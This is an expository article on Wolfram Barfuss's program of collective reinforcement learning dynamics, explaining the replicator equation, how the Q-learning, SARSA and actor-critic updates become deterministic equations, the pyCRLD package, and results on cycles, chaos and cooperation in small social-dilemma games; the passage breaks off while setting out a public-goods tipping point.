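# Wolfram Barfuss's Research Program on Collective Reinforcement Learning Dynamics and Its Tools

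## What is collective reinforcement learning dynamics, and what is it for?

Collective reinforcement learning dynamics (CRLD) uses deterministic equations to study how several reinforcement learners learn together. A reinforcement learner is a program, or a model of a person or animal, that learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favor actions that bring more reward than it expected. When several learners share an environment, each one's rewards depend on what the others do. Researchers in the field ask whether this mutual adjustment leads to cooperation, shared loss, or behavior that never settles.

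Wolfram Barfuss runs one research program in this field. He did his doctorate in theoretical physics from 2015 to 2019 at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Humboldt University Berlin, according to the University of Bonn's profile *Jun.-Prof. Dr. Wolfram Barfuss*, and has held a professorship in modeling sustainability transitions at Bonn since February 2023. In the university's announcement of his appointment, *Investigating Collective Action* (2023), he says he aims to understand how intelligent actors in complex environments look together for ways to improve their well-being. The actors can be states, cities, companies or households, and they choose among policies, technologies or ways of living. He hopes to find the conditions under which their collective behavior suddenly tips.

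Sustainability is the main purpose of collective reinforcement learning dynamics. Barfuss (2025), *Collective Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Sustainability Economics*, a talk from May 2025, starts from the "planetary commons", the natural systems that regulate the Earth and that no one country controls. The textbook remedies for an overused commons are an outside authority or private ownership, but neither is possible for the planet. Communities can look after a local commons through bottom-up arrangements, but these are hard to extend to the whole world. Designing AI systems that cooperate is a secondary purpose in the talk, which has a single slide on why intelligent technology should cooperate too.

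### A small game

*Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (Barfuss, 2024) uses a game small enough to explain most of the vocabulary. In every round, two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate by putting 5 into a common pot or defect by contributing nothing. The pot grows by a fifth and is split evenly. If both cooperate, each gains 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 2 and the defector gains 3. The game is a social dilemma because defecting earns an agent 2 more in that round whatever the partner does, yet both agents do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

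Barfuss adds a second, degraded state to the game. Each defector adds ten percentage points to the chance that the environment collapses in that round. When it collapses, both agents get −5 in that round and in every round until the environment recovers. The chance of recovery is 1% per round whatever the agents do, so recovery takes 100 rounds on average. Game theorists call this a stochastic game, a game with several environmental states in which the agents' actions affect both their rewards and the next state.

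An agent's strategy is its probability of picking each action in each state, for instance cooperating 70% of the time while the environment prospers. The agent does not know the rules, so it estimates what each action is worth and corrects the estimate after each experience. Suppose an agent that ignores future rewards expects 1 from cooperating but gets −2 because its partner defected. The reward-prediction error, the gap between the value it expected and the value the new experience suggests, is −3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent adjusts its estimate by a tenth of that error, from 1 to 0.7. Barfuss chose this kind of learning partly because neuroscientists have found that dopamine carries a similar error signal in the brain, which makes the rule a candidate model of people as well as an engineering tool.

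Most agents in this literature look ahead. The discount factor, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much they value future rewards. A reward ten rounds away is worth about a third as much as an immediate one at a discount factor of 0.9, and about a thousandth as much at 0.5. In the small game, the discount factor can change which strategy is worth more. If the partner always cooperates, always cooperating is worth 1, on a scale where a steady reward of 1 per round is worth 1. Always defecting is worth 1.55 to an agent with a discount factor of 0.5, which gives little weight to the long wait after a collapse, but only 0.2 to an agent with a discount factor of 0.8.

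If the partner switches to always defecting, the agent with a discount factor of 0.8 loses either way, about −2.74 if it always defects and −3.05 if it always cooperates, so defecting becomes the better choice. The rules of the game are the same, but the other agent's behavior has changed. The survey *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) describes each agent in such a setting as pursuing "a moving target". Q-learning, a standard algorithm, provably finds the best strategy for a single agent in a fixed environment if it tries every action often enough and its learning rate shrinks over time. That guarantee no longer holds when several agents learn at once, because the environment is no longer fixed.

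This is why Barfuss, like others before him, treats the whole group as one moving object. The strategies of all agents taken together form the joint strategy. In the small game, where choices matter only while the environment prospers, two cooperation probabilities describe it completely, and one can draw it as a point in a square. Learning moves the point, and the theory of dynamical systems supplies names for what it may do:

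- A fixed point is a joint strategy at which learning stops changing anything.
- A limit cycle is a closed loop that the joint strategy travels again and again.
- Chaos is motion that obeys exact rules but never repeats, and in which two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different behavior.
- A critical transition is a large change in what the agents learn that follows from a small change in a parameter, such as the discount factor.

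A game may have several fixed points. Each one's basin of attraction is the set of starting strategies from which learning ends at that point. The basin's size determines how likely the agents are to reach that point when they start at random.

### From evolving populations to learning agents

The mathematics came from biology. Evolutionary game theorists describe a large population in which each individual belongs to a type with a fixed way of behaving. If $x_i$ is the share of type $i$ and $f_i$ its fitness, the replicator equation gives the rate at which that share changes:

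$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f}), \qquad \bar{f} = \sum_j x_j f_j$$

Types that do better than the average $\bar{f}$ become more common, and the rest become rarer. Reinterpreting the terms turns this into an equation about learning.

| Evolution | Learning |
|---|---|
| a population | one agent |
| a type | an action |
| the share of a type | the probability of choosing the action |
| fitness | average reward |
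| mutation | exploration of other actions |

Two agents correspond to two populations, each of which forms the other's environment. In the small game's prosperous state, ignoring collapse, defecting always earns 2 more than cooperating. The equation therefore makes an agent's probability $x$ of cooperating change at the rate $-2x(1-x)$, so $x$ falls toward zero from any starting value below 1.

The correspondence is more than an analogy, and a very simple learning rule known as Cross learning shows why. Scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. After taking action $i$ and receiving reward $r_i$, the agent closes a fraction $r_i$ of the gap between its present probability of that action and certainty, and shrinks the probabilities of all other actions by the same fraction. The probability $x_i$ therefore rises by $r_i(1-x_i)$ whenever the agent picks action $i$, which happens with probability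 $x_i$, and falls by $r_j x_i$ whenever it picks some other action $j$. Averaging over these cases gives an expected change of

$$x_i\,r_i(1-x_i) - x_i\sum_{j\neq i} x_j r_j = x_i\Big(r_i - \sum_j x_j r_j\Big)$$

which is the replicator equation with reward in the place of fitness. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, made the connection rigorous for a family of learning models from 1950s psychology, in the limit where learning proceeds in continuous time. It holds under conditions. Where these fail, the two economists found that the replicator equation still shapes the learning but that a second effect enters, "probability matching", the habit of choosing an action about as often as it pays off instead of settling on the best one.

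Two groups then extended the idea independently. Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003) came from computer science and wanted to understand Q-learning, an algorithm already in wide use. In *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, they derived equations for Q-learning in games, in which the agent's preference for good actions acts like evolutionary selection and its exploration acts like mutation. Sato and Crutchfield (2002) came from the study of complex systems and arrived at the same equations in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, which a physics journal published in 2003. Their version adds a term for gradual memory loss to each agent's replicator term, which pushes the agent back toward trying all actions equally often.

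Sato and Crutchfield tested their equations on rock-scissors-paper, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and an adjustable reward for ties. In classical game theory, the equilibrium is for both players to choose all three moves with equal probability, since neither can then gain by changing strategy alone. The learners often did not settle there. With slight forgetting and a tie reward of 0.5 for one player, a tie reward of 0.025 for the other produced a limit cycle, and one of −0.365 produced chaos. Chaos occurred across a considerable part of the range of tie rewards they tested. Each agent learns only from its own rewards, without any information that it is playing a game, and the complicated pattern comes from the interaction between the two.

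The two lines of work had little contact afterward. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2019), from Barfuss's doctoral years, describes two research communities that presumably did not overlap. Physicists studied cycles and chaos but only in games with a single state. Computer scientists had equations for some games with several states, but were more interested in building better algorithms than in the dynamics those equations produce. The paper was meant to connect the two approaches by providing a general method for deriving such equations when the environment also changes. The method works mainly by letting agents gather unlimited experience between strategy changes, so that chance averages out.

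### Learning without copying

A replicator equation can describe more than one kind of process. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, point out that natural selection and social learning, in which people copy the strategies of those who do better, can both take this form in continuous time. Most theory about the evolution of cooperation assumes one or the other. Barfuss's agents use neither process and never compare their rewards with anyone else's. He excludes updating by such comparison from his definition of reinforcement learning.

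Barfuss objects that imitators have to see both what others do and how well it turns out for them, and have to share their idea of success. That is plausible among similar individuals playing a symmetric game, but much less so for a coal region and an island state, or for anyone whose options differ from their neighbor's. Geng and colleagues add that a mechanism that sustains cooperation when successful strategies spread by imitation does not necessarily sustain it when individuals learn from their own experience, so researchers have to check each mechanism again for this kind of learning.

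The behavioral evidence does not clearly favor either side. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, report experiments in which imitation accounts for roughly 62% of people's strategic choices and leaves up to 38% unexplained. They also cite recent experiments in which people responded to what others did, not to what others earned, which is awkward for models in which people copy success. Still, a theory that starts without imitation leaves out a large share of behavior. Barfuss replies that people may learn to imitate, and he hopes eventually to see social learning emerge from individual learners instead of building it in.

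### What two fields could give each other

Barfuss, Flack and colleagues made the fullest case for the program in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, published in the journal PNAS in June 2025. The fourteen researchers, two of them at Google DeepMind, come from fields that include evolutionary biology, ecology and computer science. They argue that two research traditions have each solved half of the same problem.

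Complex systems science, the first of these, studies how large-scale patterns arise from many interacting parts. Its practitioners want to understand cooperation before they try to improve it, and they prefer models simple enough to solve on paper. The agents in these models therefore have little cognition and often no environment. Most of the models can't represent how real people plan ahead, guess what others are thinking and adjust to circumstances.

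Engineers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, by contrast, want first to improve cooperation and only then to understand it. Their agents can differ from one another, take future rewards into account, and act in complex simulated environments. These environments often have no single "cooperate" action, so the agents have to discover a sequence of actions that amounts to cooperation. But the simulations are noisy, require a lot of computation, and have many adjustable settings, so when cooperation appears it can be hard to say why.

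Social scientists already have agent-based models, simulations in which individuals follow behavioral rules of any complexity. Barfuss and colleagues think this freedom is a problem. A modeler who can write any rule can get almost any result, and critics have long complained of "garbage-in-garbage-out". If the agents instead learn how to behave, the modeler has less to choose, but must still pick the learning rule, its settings and the rewards.

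Multi-agent learning can also help complex systems researchers decide what counts as cooperation. Their models usually treat cooperation as a single action, and more of it as better. Barfuss's supplement gives a counterexample. In some social dilemmas, two players earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every time, because the average of the exploiter's and the victim's rewards exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation. (In the small game above, the average is only 0.5, against 1 for mutual cooperation.) Researchers who score agents by their total reward, as is common in multi-agent learning, avoid assuming that more cooperation is always better.

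Collective reinforcement learning dynamics (CRLD) is a proposed compromise that combines learning agents and changing environments from one approach with small models and deterministic equations from the other. Barfuss Lab's software package, *Collective Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Python*, computes these equations. Barfuss and colleagues consider it "highly likely" that the phenomena they see in such equations also occur in large simulations. They do not demonstrate this, and they list the conditions under which it happens among the open questions.

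They use the term CRLD for the overlap of work in economics, sociology, machine learning, control theory, statistical mechanics and mathematical biology, and do not present it as Barfuss's invention. These fields have modeled learning as a dynamical system for quite different reasons. Economists mostly want to know whether learning reaches an equilibrium, while statistical physicists are more interested in cases where it does not. A slide in Barfuss's 2025 talk is headed "Not a new idea" and calls the foundation "interdisciplinary but scattered". His supplement lists twelve earlier studies on the learning of cooperation, two of which he co-wrote. Within the field, he works on the nonlinear dynamics of biologically inspired learners that face a problem of cooperation, often in an environment their actions can damage. The field still lacks a common theory that would explain how its many learning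 equations are related and which details of an algorithm affect the group.

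## How is a learning algorithm turned into an equation, and what does pyCRLD compute?

In 2019, Barfuss and colleagues derived their learning equations by first rewriting an agent's rule for updating its estimates as a rule for updating its strategy, then averaging out the randomness. The derivation assumes a stochastic game with a finite number of states and actions, in which every agent can see the current state and the environment cannot get permanently stuck in any state.

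### From estimates to strategies

Let $Q(s,a)$ be an agent's estimate of what action $a$ is worth in state $s$. When the agent receives a reward $r$, its reward-prediction error is

$$\delta = (1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma\,V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $V_{\text{next}}$ is the agent's value estimate for the state it has reached, and $V_{\text{now}}$ is its old estimate for the situation it has just left. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps values on the same scale as rewards. The estimate for the chosen action changes by $\alpha\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the other estimates stay the same.

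The softmax formula turns these estimates into a strategy:

$$x(s,a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ is the choice intensity. If one of two actions seems to be worth 1 more than the other, the agent picks it 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 99% of the time when $\beta$ is 5.

Now put the revised estimate $Q+\alpha\delta$ into the softmax formula. The exponential splits into $e^{\beta Q}$ and $e^{\alpha\beta\delta}$, and $e^{\beta Q}$ is proportional to the old probability of the action. The new strategy therefore follows from the old one:

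$$x_{t+1}(s,a) = \frac{x_t(s,a)\,e^{\alpha\beta\,\delta(s,a)}}{\sum_b x_t(s,b)\,e^{\alpha\beta\,\delta(s,b)}}$$

Learning multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with its error, then divides by the denominator so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. Adding the same amount to every action's error doesn't change the new probabilities, because the extra factor cancels. The rest of the derivation relies on this cancellation. Because the update multiplies probabilities, an action with probability zero keeps that probability forever, however good it would be.

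### Averaging out chance

The error still depends on chance, because the other agents' actions and the next state can vary. Barfuss and colleagues therefore let the agents learn in batches, holding their strategies fixed for $K$ interactions. For each action in each state, an agent then averages its errors over the times it took that action there, and updates once. Machine-learning engineers do something similar when they store past experiences and replay them to stabilize training.

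Because the update divides by the number of occasions, an action that the agent tried ten times in the batch counts as much as one it tried a thousand times. By contrast, an agent that learns after every interaction updates its frequent actions far more often than its rare ones.

The deterministic limit sends $K$ to infinity. The agent then meets every combination of state and action without end, and averages over its experiences become averages over probabilities. The reward for action $a$ in state $s$ turns into

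$$\bar R(s,a) = \sum_{a'}\sum_{s'} x'(s,a')\;T(s,a,a',s')\;R(s,a,a',s')$$

where $a'$ stands for the actions of all the other agents, $x'$ for the probability that they choose them, and $T$ for the probability that state $s'$ follows.

The value of the next state gets the same treatment, with one addition. Barfuss and colleagues replace the agent's estimate of that value with the true value under the present joint strategy. Averaging old estimates would not achieve this, so the agents must also use the long batch to bring their estimates up to date. The true values solve a set of linear equations, one for each state. In the public-goods game of the previous section, an agent that always defects against a constant cooperator earns 3 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, or 2.2 on average, while the environment prospers. The values of the prosperous state and the degraded state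 are then

$$V_p = (1-\gamma)\cdot 2.2 + \gamma\,(0.9\,V_p + 0.1\,V_d)$$
$$V_d = (1-\gamma)\cdot(-5) + \gamma\,(0.01\,V_p + 0.99\,V_d)$$

With a discount factor of 0.5, $V_p$ is 1.55, the value given there. A computer solves such equations for any number of states by inverting a matrix, but this becomes too slow when there are very many states.

The old estimate $V_{\text{now}}$ remains. For Q-learning and the closely related SARSA, it is the agent's estimate for the action it took. The agent formed it before the batch began, so averaging over the batch does not remove it. But inverting the softmax formula gives $Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln x(s,a)$ plus a constant that cancels because it is the same for every action in the state. The joint strategy is now the only variable in the equations, and it fully determines the next joint strategy. Barfuss also interprets the limit in other ways, for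 instance as agents having a perfect model of their surroundings.

### How the three algorithms differ

The 2019 paper does this for Q-learning, SARSA and actor-critic learning. SARSA is named after the sequence of state, action, reward, next state and next action it uses for each update. An actor-critic learner keeps two sets of numbers, the actor's preferences among actions and the critic's estimates of how good each state is.

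| Algorithm | Value given to the next state | Term for the old estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | value of the best action there | $-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln x(s,a)$ |
| SARSA | average value under the agent's own strategy | $-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln x(s,a)$ |
| Actor-critic | same as SARSA | none |

The logarithm acts as a forgetting term. At a choice intensity of 5, it adds 0.92 to the error of an action that the agent picks 1% of the time, but only 0.002 to the error of one it picks 99% of the time. This bonus for rare actions moves the strategy back toward equal probabilities unless rewards push it the other way. An actor-critic learner instead subtracts the critic's value of the whole state. That value is the same for all actions, so it cancels and has no such effect on the strategy. As long as one action keeps doing better, the preference for it grows without bound and its probability approaches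 1.

The contrast is clearest when agents' actions make no difference. In *Learning dynamics*, a chapter of course notes, Barfuss (2024) runs SARSA agents in a version of the public-goods game where they can only wait when in the degraded state. The agents learn to choose each action half the time in that state, because only the forgetting term affects their learning there. Actor-critic agents in the same position would keep their initial probabilities.

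For actor-critic learners, the learning rate and the choice intensity matter only through their product. SARSA approaches actor-critic learning as the choice intensity rises while this product stays constant. Barfuss and colleagues also note that choice intensity has units of one divided by reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten therefore requires dividing the choice intensity by ten to keep the same balance between reward and exploration.

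The replicator equation appears when the steps are small. If $\eta=\alpha\beta$ is close to zero, then $e^{\eta\delta}$ is about $1+\eta\delta$, and the actor-critic update becomes

$$x_{t+1}(s,a) - x_t(s,a) \approx \eta\,x_t(s,a)\Big(\bar Q(s,a) - \sum_b x_t(s,b)\,\bar Q(s,b)\Big)$$

where $\bar Q$ is the true value of an action under the present joint strategy. This is the replicator equation with long-term value in the place of fitness. SARSA adds the forgetting term, which then has the same form as the exploration term that Tuyls's group and Sato and Crutchfield had found for games with one state. The 2019 paper itself stays with separate steps and leaves the continuous version to later work. Even without small steps, according to *Framework*, a chapter of the supplement to the 2025 PNAS paper, the actor-critic update is exactly equivalent to a known version of replicator dynamics in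 discrete time. The size of the steps still matters, because a large one can overshoot a fixed point that a continuous path would reach.

### The documentation's example by hand

The home page of Barfuss Lab's pyCRLD documentation works through a game with two agents and a single state. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −0.5 and the defector 0.8. This game is known as a stag hunt. The page calls it a classic social dilemma, but it is not one in the strict sense used so far, because an agent whose partner cooperates does better to cooperate too.

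Suppose the partner cooperates with probability $p$. On average, cooperating then earns $1.5p-0.5$ and defecting earns $0.8p$, a difference of $0.7p-0.5$. Cooperating therefore earns more when $p$ exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

The example uses actor-critic agents with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Two default settings affect the arithmetic. pyCRLD's *Strategy Actor-Critic* page gives the default choice intensity as 1, and by default the package leaves out the factor $1-\gamma$. The product $\alpha\beta$ is therefore 0.1, and rewards count in full. The discount factor has no effect here, because the next state is always the same one and its value cancels. (A user who switches the factor $1-\gamma$ on shrinks all rewards to a tenth, and learning takes about ten times as many steps.)

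With two actions, the update is easiest to write in terms of odds. Each step multiplies the agent's odds of cooperating, $x/(1-x)$, by $e^{0.1(0.7p-0.5)}$. If two agents start with the same probability of cooperating, their probabilities stay equal, so one column is enough for both.

| | Both start at 0.5 | Both start at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for cooperating | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Average reward for defecting | 0.40 | 0.72 |
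| Advantage of cooperating | −0.15 | 0.13 |
| Factor applied to the odds | $e^{-0.015}\approx 0.985$ | $e^{0.013}\approx 1.013$ |
| Cooperation after one step | 0.496 | 0.901 |
| Cooperation after 100 steps | about 0.04 | about 0.98 |

If both agents start at the same level of cooperation, they end in full cooperation when that level is above 5/7 and in full defection when it is below. If they start at different levels, a more cooperative agent can make up for a less cooperative one, within limits. For example, when one agent starts at 0.9, the pair learns to cooperate only if the other starts above about 0.46, and otherwise learns to defect.

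In the same example, the limit averages away a lot of sampling noise. If both agents cooperate with probability 0.5, each tries each action about 50 times in a batch of 100 interactions. The measured advantage of cooperating then has a standard error of about 0.12, almost as large as the true value of −0.15, so cooperating would wrongly look better in roughly one batch in ten. A batch of 10,000 reduces the standard error to 0.012.

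SARSA agents can behave quite differently in this game. pyCRLD's *Strategy SARSA* page plots them against actor-critic agents at choice intensities of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. One can find where they settle by looking for strategies that the update leaves unchanged, which gives the condition

$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = \beta\,(0.7x-0.5)$$

At the default choice intensity of 1, SARSA has a single solution, and both agents end up cooperating about 45% of the time wherever they start. At 10 there is still only one solution, with 0.7% cooperation. A second stable outcome, with high cooperation, appears only when the choice intensity passes about 17. At 100 the result is close to that of the actor-critic agents, with nearly full cooperation or nearly full defection depending on the start. The default is therefore harmless for actor-critic learning, but with SARSA it hides the two stable outcomes that the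 example is meant to show.

### The package

pyCRLD is a Python package that carries out these calculations for any small game. The user describes the game in two tables. According to pyCRLD's *Environment Base* page, one gives the probability of every next state for every combination of state and actions, and the other gives each agent's reward for every such transition. The modeler, unlike the agents, has to know all the rules. A third, optional table sets what each agent can observe.

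pyCRLD comes with several games, including the stag hunt above and the public-goods game with a degraded state. The *History Embedding* page describes a wrapper that turns a one-shot game into one where agents base their choice on previous actions, so users can study strategies such as tit-for-tat. The *Uncertain Social Dilemma* page covers agents that may mistake one state for another, which the 2019 paper left for future work. In its example, a 20% chance of misreading the state hardly alters the learning, and the effect becomes clear only at 45%. At 50%, observations carry no information, so the agents learn the same behavior in both states.

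Most of pyCRLD's agent classes work directly with strategies, as in the derivation. The *Value Base* page documents a second kind that tracks value estimates instead. These agents can use a different choice rule, epsilon-greedy, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest and occasionally picks one at random.

Once a user has combined a game with a set of agents, three kinds of output are available:

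- Averages for a given joint strategy, such as each agent's expected reward, the value of each state, and the share of time the environment spends in it.
- A trajectory, meaning the sequence of joint strategies from a chosen starting point.
- A flow plot, which draws arrows across the space of strategies to show where learning leads from each point.

pyCRLD's *Base* page lists a default of 100 steps for the trajectory function and no test for whether learning has stopped. The default is too short for the stag hunt on the *FlowPlot* page, where a run took 287 steps to settle.

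Flow plots can mislead too. Their arrows show reward-prediction errors unless the user asks for actual changes in strategy. The two differ most at the edges, where an error can be large while the strategy barely changes. In a game with several states, a two-dimensional plot can show only part of the joint strategy. The package fills in the rest at random and averages over only three draws by default, while the supplement's *Multi-stability* chapter uses 64.

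The number of agents is the tightest limit. To average over the other agents' actions quickly, pyCRLD builds a table of zeros and ones with $N^N M^{2N}$ entries for $N$ agents with $M$ actions each. With two actions, that is 64 entries for two agents, 3.2 million for five, 191 million for six and 13.5 billion for seven, so an ordinary computer can handle about six agents. pyCRLD also can't handle environments with continuous states, because every state needs its own place in the tables. It only partly supports games that end. Users can mark final states, but the documentation describes their meaning as "not fully resolved yet".

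The deterministic classes also don't show how noise affects learning. To study that, users have to supply an ordinary learning algorithm, which can play the same game one interaction at a time through a standard interface for reinforcement learning software. They can then compare the equations with a noisy learner under identical rules.

pyCRLD is free under the GNU General Public License and runs on Python 3.7 or later. The version number in its configuration file, *settings.ini*, is 0.0.1 (Barfuss, 2023). In September 2025, Barfuss Lab's GitHub repository listed four contributors and still had no numbered releases. Users install the package straight from the repository, so they get whatever code is there that day. Recording the exact revision makes it easier to repeat a calculation years later.

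### The course chapter and the supplement

The easiest introduction is the *Learning dynamics* chapter, from a course on modeling human-environment interactions that Barfuss taught at Bonn in 2024/2025. It shows each step of the derivation next to the source code that carries it out. The strategy update takes only a few lines, which multiply the strategies by an exponential and divide by the sum. Barfuss says students could program the equations themselves, but they do not have to.

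The exercises use two SARSA agents in the public-goods game. Students first run the learning from random starting points and see it end in either cooperation or defection. They then change the discount factor, the likelihood of a collapse and the damage it causes, and see how the flow plot shifts. In a later exercise, one agent starts at a cooperation probability of 0.95 while the other's starting probability varies in tiny steps. The outcome changes from full defection to full cooperation as that probability rises from 0.18967 to 0.18973. The last exercise raises the discount factor from 0.6 to about 0.9 and lowers it again while the agents keep learning, to test whether they return along the same path.

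The supplement to the PNAS paper, which Barfuss published in June 2024, is meant for researchers. It consists of notebooks, which mix text with runnable code, and a file that installs the required software. The notebooks reproduce every simulation in the paper and also contain general-purpose scripts. Those in the *Simulation Scripts* chapter spread starting strategies evenly over the space of possible strategies and compute a trajectory from each to estimate the size of a basin of attraction. A researcher can replace the game with another and keep the rest. The supplement describes the package as "in its early stages of development", so a new game is worth checking by hand at one or two points, as with the stag hunt, before trusting a large scan.

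## What do the equations show when agents learn together?

Learning can settle on one outcome, cycle forever or become chaotic, depending on the game, the algorithm and how much the agents value future rewards. The evidence comes from small model games, mostly with two agents, two actions and two states.

### Cycles and chaos

Agents with opposed interests have good reason to keep changing their behavior. In 2019, Barfuss and colleagues tested their equations on Matching Pennies, which they describe as a penalty kick. The keeper and the kicker each choose left or right. The keeper gets 1 if they choose the same side, and otherwise the kicker gets 1. In the two-state version, the agents swap roles whenever agent 1 goes left as keeper or right as kicker, so agent 1 alone controls who plays which role. If both choose at random, each earns 0.5 per round on average.

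All agents had a choice intensity of 5 and began from the same lopsided joint strategy.

| Discount factor | Learning rate | Q-learning and SARSA | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | settle on equal probabilities after about 600 steps | apparently chaotic |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | limit cycle | oscillates, then sticks at the edge |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | settle | apparently chaotic |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | settle, but sooner | apparently chaotic |

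The forgetting term of Q-learning and SARSA accounts for most of the difference, because equal probabilities happen to be the equilibrium of this game. Any cycling in these two algorithms comes from a high learning rate, which makes each update overshoot, but their average reward still stays at about 0.5.

Barfuss and colleagues tested for chaos by computing the largest Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda$. If two copies of the agents start with strategies a tiny distance $d$ apart, the distance after $t$ steps is on average roughly $d\,e^{\lambda t}$. Small differences therefore shrink if $\lambda$ is negative, but grow exponentially if it is positive, which is a key sign of chaos.

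Actor-critic agents had a positive exponent at every setting in the scan, yet some of them eventually stopped changing their behavior. In one such run, agent 1 won every round. Agent 2 would have gained by switching sides, but its probability of doing so had fallen to zero, and the update cannot raise a probability that is already zero. In exact arithmetic the probability would shrink without ever reaching zero, so the computer probably rounded it to zero.

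The positive exponent is still correct in that case. At a learning rate of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.1, agent 2's odds of switching would grow about 37-fold with each update if they were not zero. An almost identical pair of agents would therefore soon behave differently. The exponent reflects an unstable resting point, not ongoing chaos.

Geng, Barfuss and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games*, studied nearly the same game in continuous time, where steps are infinitely small and cannot overshoot. With a discount factor of 0, the strategies follow closed loops. At 0.5 they follow more intricate paths on the surface of a doughnut, and at 0.95 they are chaotic. Shifting the starting point by 0.001 made no visible difference to the path at 0 or 0.5, but at 0.95 the two paths gradually separated. The largest Lyapunov exponent is zero up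 to a critical discount factor and positive above it.

Patience matters here because it connects the two states. An agent that ignores the future in effect plays two separate penalty games, while a patient agent's choice as keeper also depends on how well it expects to do as kicker. The 2019 equations gave positive exponents even at a discount factor of 0.1, plausibly because they move in finite steps, and each step along a closed loop lands slightly off it.

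The chaos subsides with entropy regularization, a technique engineers use to encourage exploration by adding a bonus for unpredictable behavior to an agent's reward. Its effect on the strategy has the same form as SARSA's forgetting term. Geng and colleagues proved that it acts like friction, steadily shrinking any small cloud of starting strategies when measured in the logarithms of the probabilities. Friction alone does not rule out chaos, as Sato and Crutchfield's forgetful rock-scissors-paper players showed. But in this game, simulated agents from ten random starting points all approached equal probabilities. Geng and colleagues call this result "fair cooperation", although one agent's gain in the game is always the other's loss.

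Irregular motion can also occur when agents can gain from cooperating, though perhaps rarely. Barfuss ran a Prisoner's Dilemma from 500 random starting points, with actor-critic agents that remember the previous round. Only three runs had not settled after 2,500 steps.

### Three outcomes in a Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard social dilemma for two agents. Geng and colleagues gave it two states, one prosperous and one degraded. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by $c$ and raises its partner's by $b_1$ in the prosperous state or by a smaller amount, $b_2$, in the degraded state. The next round takes place in the prosperous state if both agents cooperate and in the degraded state if either defects.

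Without entropy regularization, actor-critic learning has three possible stable outcomes. The last column gives an example with $c=1$, $b_1=3$ and $b_2=1.5$.

| What both agents learn | Stable when | Discount factor in the example |
|---|---|---|
| always defect | always | any |
| cooperate only in the prosperous state | $\gamma > c/b_1$ | above 0.33 |
| always cooperate | $\gamma > c/(b_1-b_2)$ | above 0.67 |

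Cooperating only in the prosperous state resembles grim trigger, a strategy in repeated games that cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever. An agent that keeps cooperating earns $b_1-c$ every round, worth $(b_1-c)/(1-\gamma)$ in total. If it defects, it earns $b_1$ once and nothing afterward, because both agents then defect in the degraded state. Cooperation is worth more when $\gamma$ exceeds $c/b_1$.

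In evolutionary theory, the same formula is the condition for direct reciprocity, in which individuals cooperate because they expect to meet again. The probability of another meeting replaces the discount factor. Geng and colleagues conclude that cooperation among learning agents follows the same basic principle as cooperation in biology.

The match is exact in this game, but it depends on the rules. The agents cannot see each other's actions, so they can respond to a defection only because it always degrades the environment. The environment therefore serves as their memory, and it would be a less reliable one if it degraded slowly or at random.

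Always cooperating is stable only with a further incentive, a prosperous state worth returning to, so it is never stable if $b_1=b_2$. Always defecting is stable at every discount factor, so agents that start with little cooperation keep defecting. In the example that Geng and colleagues simulated, moderate entropy regularization makes the cooperative outcome the only stable one, though it also makes agents defect occasionally. With too much regularization, the agents choose at random.

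But exploration is not always an advantage. In 2019, Barfuss and colleagues used a different two-state Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents do best by taking turns exploiting each other, for an average reward of 5 each. With a discount factor of 0.45, actor-critic agents learned to take turns when they started from one point, but learned to always defect when they started from another. SARSA agents came close to 5 from both starting points, and Q-learning agents fell clearly short.

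Taking turns also requires the agents to differ slightly at the start. Agents that all began at 50% cooperation never came close to taking turns, while agents that began at 51% in one state and 49% in the other learned to do so once the discount factor was high enough. Two identical agents in a symmetric game always change in the same way, so one cannot come to exploit the other.

### A game with a tipping point

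The program's main example for sustainability is the public-goods game introduced earlier. Defecting raises an agent's payoff by 2 but adds ten percentage points to the risk of collapse. After a collapse, the chance of recovery is 1% per round.

Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, asked when cooperation can last in a game of this kind. With these parameters, the condition follows from comparing an agent's gain from one defection with its expected loss, when its partner always cooperates. If the defection causes a collapse, the agent gets −5 in that round instead of 3, a loss of 8. In every degraded round after that, it gets −5 instead of 1, a loss of 6. Cooperation is therefore stable if

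$$2 < 0.1\,(8 + 6H), \qquad H = \frac{\gamma}{1-0.99\,\gamma}$$

Here $H$ is the number of later degraded rounds, with distant rounds counting for less. The condition holds when $H$ is above 2, which means a discount factor above 0.671. A similar calculation for a partner who always defects shows that defection stops being stable at 0.911. The game thus has three regimes:

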